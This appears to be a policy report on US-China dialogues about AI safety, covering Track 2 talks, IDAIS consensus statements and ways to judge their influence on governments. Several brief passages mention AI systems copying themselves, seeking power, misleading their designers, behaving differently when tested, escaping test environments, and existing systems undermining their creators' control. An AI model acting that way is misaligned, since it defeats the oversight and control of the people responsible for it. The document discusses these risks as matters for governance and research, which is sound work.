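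Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap on the transparency of algorithms, the reliability of AI systems, the need to involve many kinds of stakeholders, and the use of AI to improve safety. They recommend that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep AI from non-state actors. Governments and companies could discuss technical standards for reliability, and industry groups could work with Chinese companies on tracing the origin of online content. For Track 2, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest new approaches to safety and governance that governments have not yet taken up.

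The comparison is less useful as a guide to disagreements, because Siddiqui and colleagues set aside topics that were too sensitive or tied to existing tensions. Similar wording can also hide different aims. Kimmel notes that Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in a July 2026 speech. Such phrases may refer to protecting users, or to protecting a country's own technology industry from foreign threats. The comparison was also published on the day Trump returned to office, so the American policy documents it uses predate his second administration.

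Chinese participants in Track 2 have published what they want to discuss. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy had held fourteen rounds of its dialogue with Brookings by June 2026. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, asks for joint discussions of safety testing and better communication about major AI incidents. She is particularly concerned about cyberattacks and biological misuse. To these concerns, her colleague Sun Chenghao adds loss of control over advanced AI, terrorists' use of it, deepfakes and unemployment.

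Sun also thinks nuclear weapons are too sensitive for much transparency in the near future. He would build on the 2024 statement that humans must control decisions to use them, perhaps by extending the principle to other strategic weapons. Experts in Track 2 dialogues could start working out which weapons the extended principle would cover.

### Kimmel's poll

In September 2026 Kimmel published a poll on twelve possible topics for the official dialogue. The respondents were seven former US officials with experience of talks with China and six people from Track 2 dialogues or AI safety. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress on it, and for its value in reducing serious risks.

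Both groups thought cooperation on the topics was valuable, but the former officials rated only two above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics stood out: AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Three of these are similar to topics that Siddiqui and colleagues recommend for governments, but this is not independent confirmation, because Kimmel took some of the twelve topics from their work.

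With such small groups, one person can change the order of the topics. If one of the seven officials raised a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by nearly 0.3 on a 1-to-5 scale. Kimmel also recruited the officials from personal contacts, and the others from contacts and referrals. The poll therefore cannot show what former officials or Track 2 participants think in general.

The gap between the groups is more striking because it appeared on nearly every topic. But the same few people rated all twelve topics, so two or three optimists could have produced much of it. The gap could also exist because former officials have seen many talks with China fail, or because people who expect nothing from dialogue seldom join one. The poll doesn't show which group is right.

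An organiser can still use the results to plan conversations. If former officials doubt that governments can make progress on a topic, the organiser should ask them why before adding it to the agenda. They may even give a reason to discuss it in Track 2, since Kimmel asked only about official talks.

### Safety in parallel or joint commitments

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did. The two would share selected information about new threats and ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. Sheehan would use Track 2 for the less sensitive exchanges and the official dialogue for the rest. He would treat any binding agreement as a bonus.

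Sheehan offers a rough test for what to share. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, and a 2% gain could matter a great deal if it helped a model design pathogens. The test is more useful for comparing techniques. A method for detecting abnormal behaviour, for example, is likely to pass more easily than a general improvement to training. If technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan suggests that participants discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

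Americans could also learn from China's experience of regulating AI. Chinese regulators require companies to register and test models, and have set rules for labelling AI-generated content. Sheehan thinks Americans could adapt some of these methods, but does not want the United States to copy the system, parts of which conflict with free speech.

Sheehan also hopes that each side will learn how well the other understands the risks. If Chinese officials say they take a danger "very seriously", Americans need not believe them, but a detailed conversation often shows whether they have thought about it. Such conversations partly conflict with the advice on red teaming, because the details that show understanding may also reveal what a model can do. Asking about a published method or a fictional model would reduce the problem.

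At a Brookings event in October 2026, Sheehan suggested two technical subjects: how to test models that may behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that models cannot escape. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting with limited information about AI incidents, including incidents already in the news. China Daily, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported both suggestions.

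Others want the two governments to make commitments to each other. The title of the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for them to consider jointly managing how fast the most advanced AI develops. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants agreements that put some limits on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

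MacCarthy and Schonander agree with Sheehan. They point out that in 2024 each government already had its own reasons for wanting humans to control nuclear weapons. Diplomats negotiated when and how to announce this, and neither government's restraint depended on the other's.

Sheehan's approach works when a safety measure benefits a country acting alone. A company that tests its model for dangerous abilities reduces the risk of an accident even if its rivals test nothing. But a country that pauses the training of a powerful model may fall behind if the other country continues, so it would want a commitment in return. Sheehan's approach does not provide for one, and he accepts that it might not be enough.

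The two approaches also differ over bargaining. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials offered more work on safety only in exchange for looser chip export controls. Scott Singer, in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), recalls that the Chinese experts at the 2024 Geneva meeting wanted those controls lifted, so the subject is likely to come up. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the official talks, along with Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to restrict its open models. A Track 2 group can discuss these subjects more freely, but they could easily take up the whole meeting.

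### Is arms control a useful model?

At the Brookings event, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. Nuclear negotiators could count missiles, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous an AI model is. Lewis thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic subjects.

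Lewis is not against talking to Chinese experts. He has for years led unofficial talks with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese think tank, according to *James Andrew Lewis*, his profile from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

Kimmel has a different doubt, about whether China would agree to a deal like Plan A, a proposal for the two countries to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He argues that China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain it, and that it has been reluctant to accept the transparency that arms control requires. China appears to be building up its nuclear forces to match the United States before it negotiates limits, and he expects it to treat AI similarly.

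Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They note that countries are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly increase their power, which suggests how much a government would give up by accepting limits.

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) are more favourable in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. They warn that leading AI companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules. If so, governments that wait for better data may start negotiating too late.

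Track 2 participants can work on part of this problem without settling the argument. Bucknall and colleagues recommend research on verification, such as ways to check how much computing power a company used to train a model. This research would probably do little to advance AI, and it could supply some of the data that Lewis says is missing.

Verification can itself leak sensitive information, because an inspector in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Engineers could try to design an equivalent for data centres that reveals the agreed facts and little else. To guard against hidden backdoors, they could publish the code and pay outsiders to find flaws in it.

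## Getting results to governments and judging the effect

An idea from an unofficial meeting reduces risk only if someone with authority acts on it. Organisers of AI dialogues have tried to reach such people through signed public statements, quiet work for officials and jointly published summaries. These methods leave different amounts of evidence for a funder who later wants to know whether a dialogue changed anything.

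### Signed public statements

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) sign an agreed statement at each meeting and publish it in English and Chinese. Four computer scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI labs, organises the meetings with local partners.

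Most signatories are academics. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre, lists the 19 who signed the first statement. Company staff joined later, including Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, in Beijing and Sam Bowman of Anthropic in Venice. Ong Chen Hui, an executive at the Singapore government's digital technology agency, also signed in Venice. Her presence arguably made that meeting Track 1.5, although no serving American or Chinese official signed.

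| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Register powerful models with governments; let outsiders audit them; shut down any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Adopt five red lines; make developers show that their systems will not cross them |
| Venice, September 2024 | Create an international body to prepare for emergencies; require safety cases; pay for research on verification |
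| Shanghai, July 2025 | Test and monitor advanced models; agree red lines that others can verify; design AI to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Protect critical infrastructure; delay the release of models with dangerous hacking abilities; screen orders for synthetic genetic material |

A red line is something that AI developers or systems should never do. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing signatories wanted to rule out any AI system that:

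- can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- takes actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- can carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

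A country would lose access to global markets if an international audit found its AI rules too weak to prevent this.

The Venice meeting dealt with enforcement. Gardels prints its proposals in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. An international body would bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that countries adopted a minimum set of measures, such as registering models. Developers would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is unlikely to cause harm. For models above an early-warning threshold, governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. New funds, eventually worth a third of spending on AI research and development, would finance research into ways to check the claims of developers and of other states.

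Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting, calls this the first consensus among leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good, but the Oxford signatories had called AI safety a "global public good" eleven months earlier. Funders should check such claims against the earlier statements, which are easy to find.

The later statements are more urgent. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier signatories mostly described future risks, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems could and did undermine their creators' attempts to control them. The London signatories warned that people with little technical capacity would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

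The requests also became more practical. The Beijing signatories wanted no AI to be capable of serious cyberattacks. Two years later, the London signatories asked developers to check the identity of people using the models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and to give defenders early access (full text in Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). The London signatories therefore seem to accept that such models exist.

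IDAIS participants also take their statements to officials in person. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that they presented the Beijing red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". It doesn't name the officials, and expressing enthusiasm doesn't commit a ministry to anything. But a signed statement gives a later evaluator a date, exact wording and a list of people to interview.

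### Quiet work for officials

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) kept a low profile in their talks. Brookings explained in April 2024 that this was partly to help the US and Chinese governments gain confidence in dealing directly with each other. The two teams met in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation.

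The same article, published weeks before the official talks in Geneva, reported that the teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and take responsibility for it.

The teams were also writing a glossary, and discussed its first six terms in Munich in February 2024. For terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", they compared the definitions each government's agencies had published rather than negotiate a compromise. An official can use such a comparison without accepting anything the other side wants.

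The deniability that Edelman values also makes the dialogue hard to evaluate, even after seven years. Officials who want to be able to disown an idea have a reason not to credit the dialogue, so their silence is only weak evidence that it had no effect, though it doesn't suggest that the dialogue succeeded in secret either.

A convenor can avoid some of this by keeping a confidential log. After each briefing, someone writes down the date, the official's post, the idea and how the official reacted. If a similar policy appears two years later, the funder can check the log instead of relying on participants' memories. The log should leave out who proposed the idea at the meeting, because the Chatham House Rule still applies.

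### A joint summary

CISS also held four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025, in partnership with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation based in Geneva. The two hosts published their conclusions in Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The participants worked through two scenarios. In the first, a military AI system misidentified a civilian ship, and the countries involved had no standard way to contact each other about it. In the second, set on land, they discussed who would be accountable if an AI-enabled weapon had unintended consequences. They recommended sharing more information about incidents and dealing with technical problems, such as unreliable systems, first. They also wanted militaries to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to think.

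A ministry can circulate a summary like this more easily than one participant's private notes, and both hosts endorse it. But it names no participants and mostly reports the group's overall views. A reader cannot tell which points the Chinese or European participants resisted, or how a navy should slow down a decision when a missile may be approaching.

The hosts want the dialogue to have more influence on policy and recommend inviting people from defence and foreign policy institutions as observers. If those observers were serving officials, the meetings would become Track 1.5.

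### Four questions about transfer

Transfer is the passage of ideas from an unofficial dialogue into official policy or official talks. An evaluator can ask:

- **Was the idea in the dialogue first?** Dated statements and minutes can show this. If officials had proposed it already, the dialogue may still have helped it spread.
- **Did a participant carry it to officials?** Useful evidence includes a record of a briefing, or a participant who later joined the government.
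- **Do officials credit the dialogue?** Their word counts for more than the organiser's.
- **Would it have happened anyway?** The evaluator should look for other routes by which officials could have reached the same idea.

If the answer is yes only to the first question, the evaluator has shown only that one event followed another. To document influence, the evaluator also needs evidence that someone carried the idea to officials, or that officials credit the dialogue. Nobody can answer the last question with certainty, but considering it helps show how much difference the dialogue could have made.

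### The nuclear statement of 2024

Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024. Brookings had published a very similar principle seven months earlier.

However, the idea was already American policy. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States would seek a global accord to stop AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without human involvement, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* adds that the United States had made its own commitment to human control before the two presidents met in November 2023. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams may have agreed on the principle even earlier, since they began meeting in 2019, but the April 2024 article does not say when.

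Any effect the dialogue had was therefore more likely to be in Beijing. Sources disagree about how much persuading Chinese officials needed. Joe Wang, a former US official, told Breaking Defense before the 2023 summit that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit", and that even "the craziest dictator" could probably accept this one. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* disagrees, on the grounds that China distrusts American proposals to reduce risk and Russia had opposed similar language. According to Asialink, the statement took more than a year to negotiate.

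Chinese experts could have reassured their own officials during a negotiation that long. But it must have begun by November 2023, months before Brookings published the principle. Neither the Brookings article nor Hass and Edelman's podcast names anyone who took the idea to Chinese officials.

China's government could also have influenced the dialogue. CISS does research for China's foreign ministry and other ministries, so its experts may have known what officials would accept. If so, their agreement was an early sign of China's position rather than a cause of it. American negotiators could still have found that sign useful.

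The official record does not credit Track 2. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) mentions the governments' dialogue on AI and their resolutions at the United Nations, but no unofficial talks. Tsinghua CISS, which co-hosted the Track 2 dialogue with Brookings, also describes the leaders' consensus as following the official meeting in Geneva. At an event in January 2025, Brookings said it was "proud" that the presidents had endorsed a principle that participants in the Track 2 dialogue had agreed on.

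Brookings and Tsinghua would also have to share any credit with the military dialogue that met in Thailand in May 2024, which covered AI in nuclear command and control too, according to DefenseScoop. The evidence shows that the Brookings-Tsinghua talks came before the declaration, which makes a supporting role plausible, but it does not document influence. The declaration was also a limited achievement because, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, it was not a formal agreement.

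### The Beijing red line on self-copying

Evidence of influence is clearer for the red line against AI systems that copy themselves, but it concerns a laboratory rather than a ministry. In July 2025, sixteen months after the Beijing meeting, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a framework for managing severe risks from AI. The framework sets red lines and early-warning signs for several dangers, including self-replication. The laboratory and its partners then tested 18 leading models against them.

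Several people connect the two documents. Two of the laboratory's scientists, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, had signed the Venice statement, which called on developers to show that their systems would not cross red lines such as those in the Beijing statement. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework, and its chief executive signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai the same week.

There is less evidence of an effect on government. The organisers presented the red lines to Chinese officials. In the announcement of the Venice meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements in writing their policies. But he is one of the convenors, and he did not name a policy. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng of China's state planning commission praised Chinese thinking on safety and gave as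 his example the laboratory's own "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability.

The laboratory might have chosen this red line without IDAIS. Concordia AI says the framework resembles those of AI developers around the world, so the red line could have come from one of those. IDAIS delivered its results to officials and plausibly influenced one Chinese developer, but this case does not show that it changed government policy.

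MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that China's foreign ministry supported discussion of an international institution for AI in October 2023, almost a year before the Venice proposal for an international body. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation ten months after Venice, and an evaluator who overlooked the ministry's earlier support could easily give the Venice proposal too much credit.

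### The sceptics' case

The most common doubt is that outsiders lack authority. Hass has heard it in government and since leaving. Kyle Chan of Brookings made a related point about official talks in October 2026. According to China Daily, he said a "green light from the top in China" matters. Without one, Chinese experts may have nobody in government ready to receive their ideas.

Edelman accepts that Track 2 participants "are not the government" but says they can do groundwork that officials have no time for. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began four years before the two presidents endorsed official talks on AI, which shows that experts can start without a signal from leaders. But governments may not use the results until they get one.

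Experts may prepare a proposal for years before a crisis frightens governments into wanting it. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of the crisis, the two governments had signed agreements on a hotline and a partial test ban. The paper argues that Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience and would see any limit on China's AI capabilities as arms control.

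It is also unclear whether Chinese participants speak for themselves, partly because CISS does work for ministries. The Carnegie Endowment raised a similar question in June 2025 about CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, judging that the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, while the government's immediate priority was economic growth through AI. Beijing might likewise let experts talk about safety because this makes China look responsible.

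Edelman answers that the dialogue depends on "mutual interest" rather than trust. He also finds it significant that Chinese participants say AI is moving too fast for their own government to keep up. Telling foreigners this is unflattering to their government, which suggests that they do more than repeat official lines. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also argues that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. The argument is strongest for dangers that both governments fear, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, and weaker where one side could gain from the other's restraint.

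Two countries can also agree on a text but define its terms differently, and Kimmel warns that such an agreement carries little weight. His example is a 2015 promise not to support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping one's own companies. The promise did not last, because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that the aim of the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary was to understand "why we define things differently". But a glossary cannot make two governments want the same thing, and the Americans could not have learned what a Chinese hacker was thinking from any definition of "intent".

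Kimmel also describes the case made by unnamed China hawks, who argue that Chinese negotiators have little reason to give anything up and may prolong talks to delay binding rules. Either government may want a dialogue only to have something to announce after a summit. The hawks add that China has been slow to honour earlier commitments on trade and cybersecurity, so the United States could make concessions and get little in return.

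Kimmel calls these "fair points" but doesn't think they rule out cooperation. He would leave export controls to economic talks and accept that the two countries will never agree on censorship. On dangers that threaten both, he thinks they could begin by sharing information they would lose little by revealing. Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat, goes further in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). She values talks with Chinese officials partly because they help Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This argument may reassure hawks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese participants a good reason to say less.

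The hawks' objection is stronger against official talks than against Track 2, because Track 2 participants have no concessions to offer and no regulator has to wait for them to finish. Signed public statements carry a different risk, since American scientists who call for limits on AI can put much more pressure on Congress than Chinese scientists can put on Beijing. Signatories can reduce this imbalance by asking for measures that apply to both countries and that each can verify.
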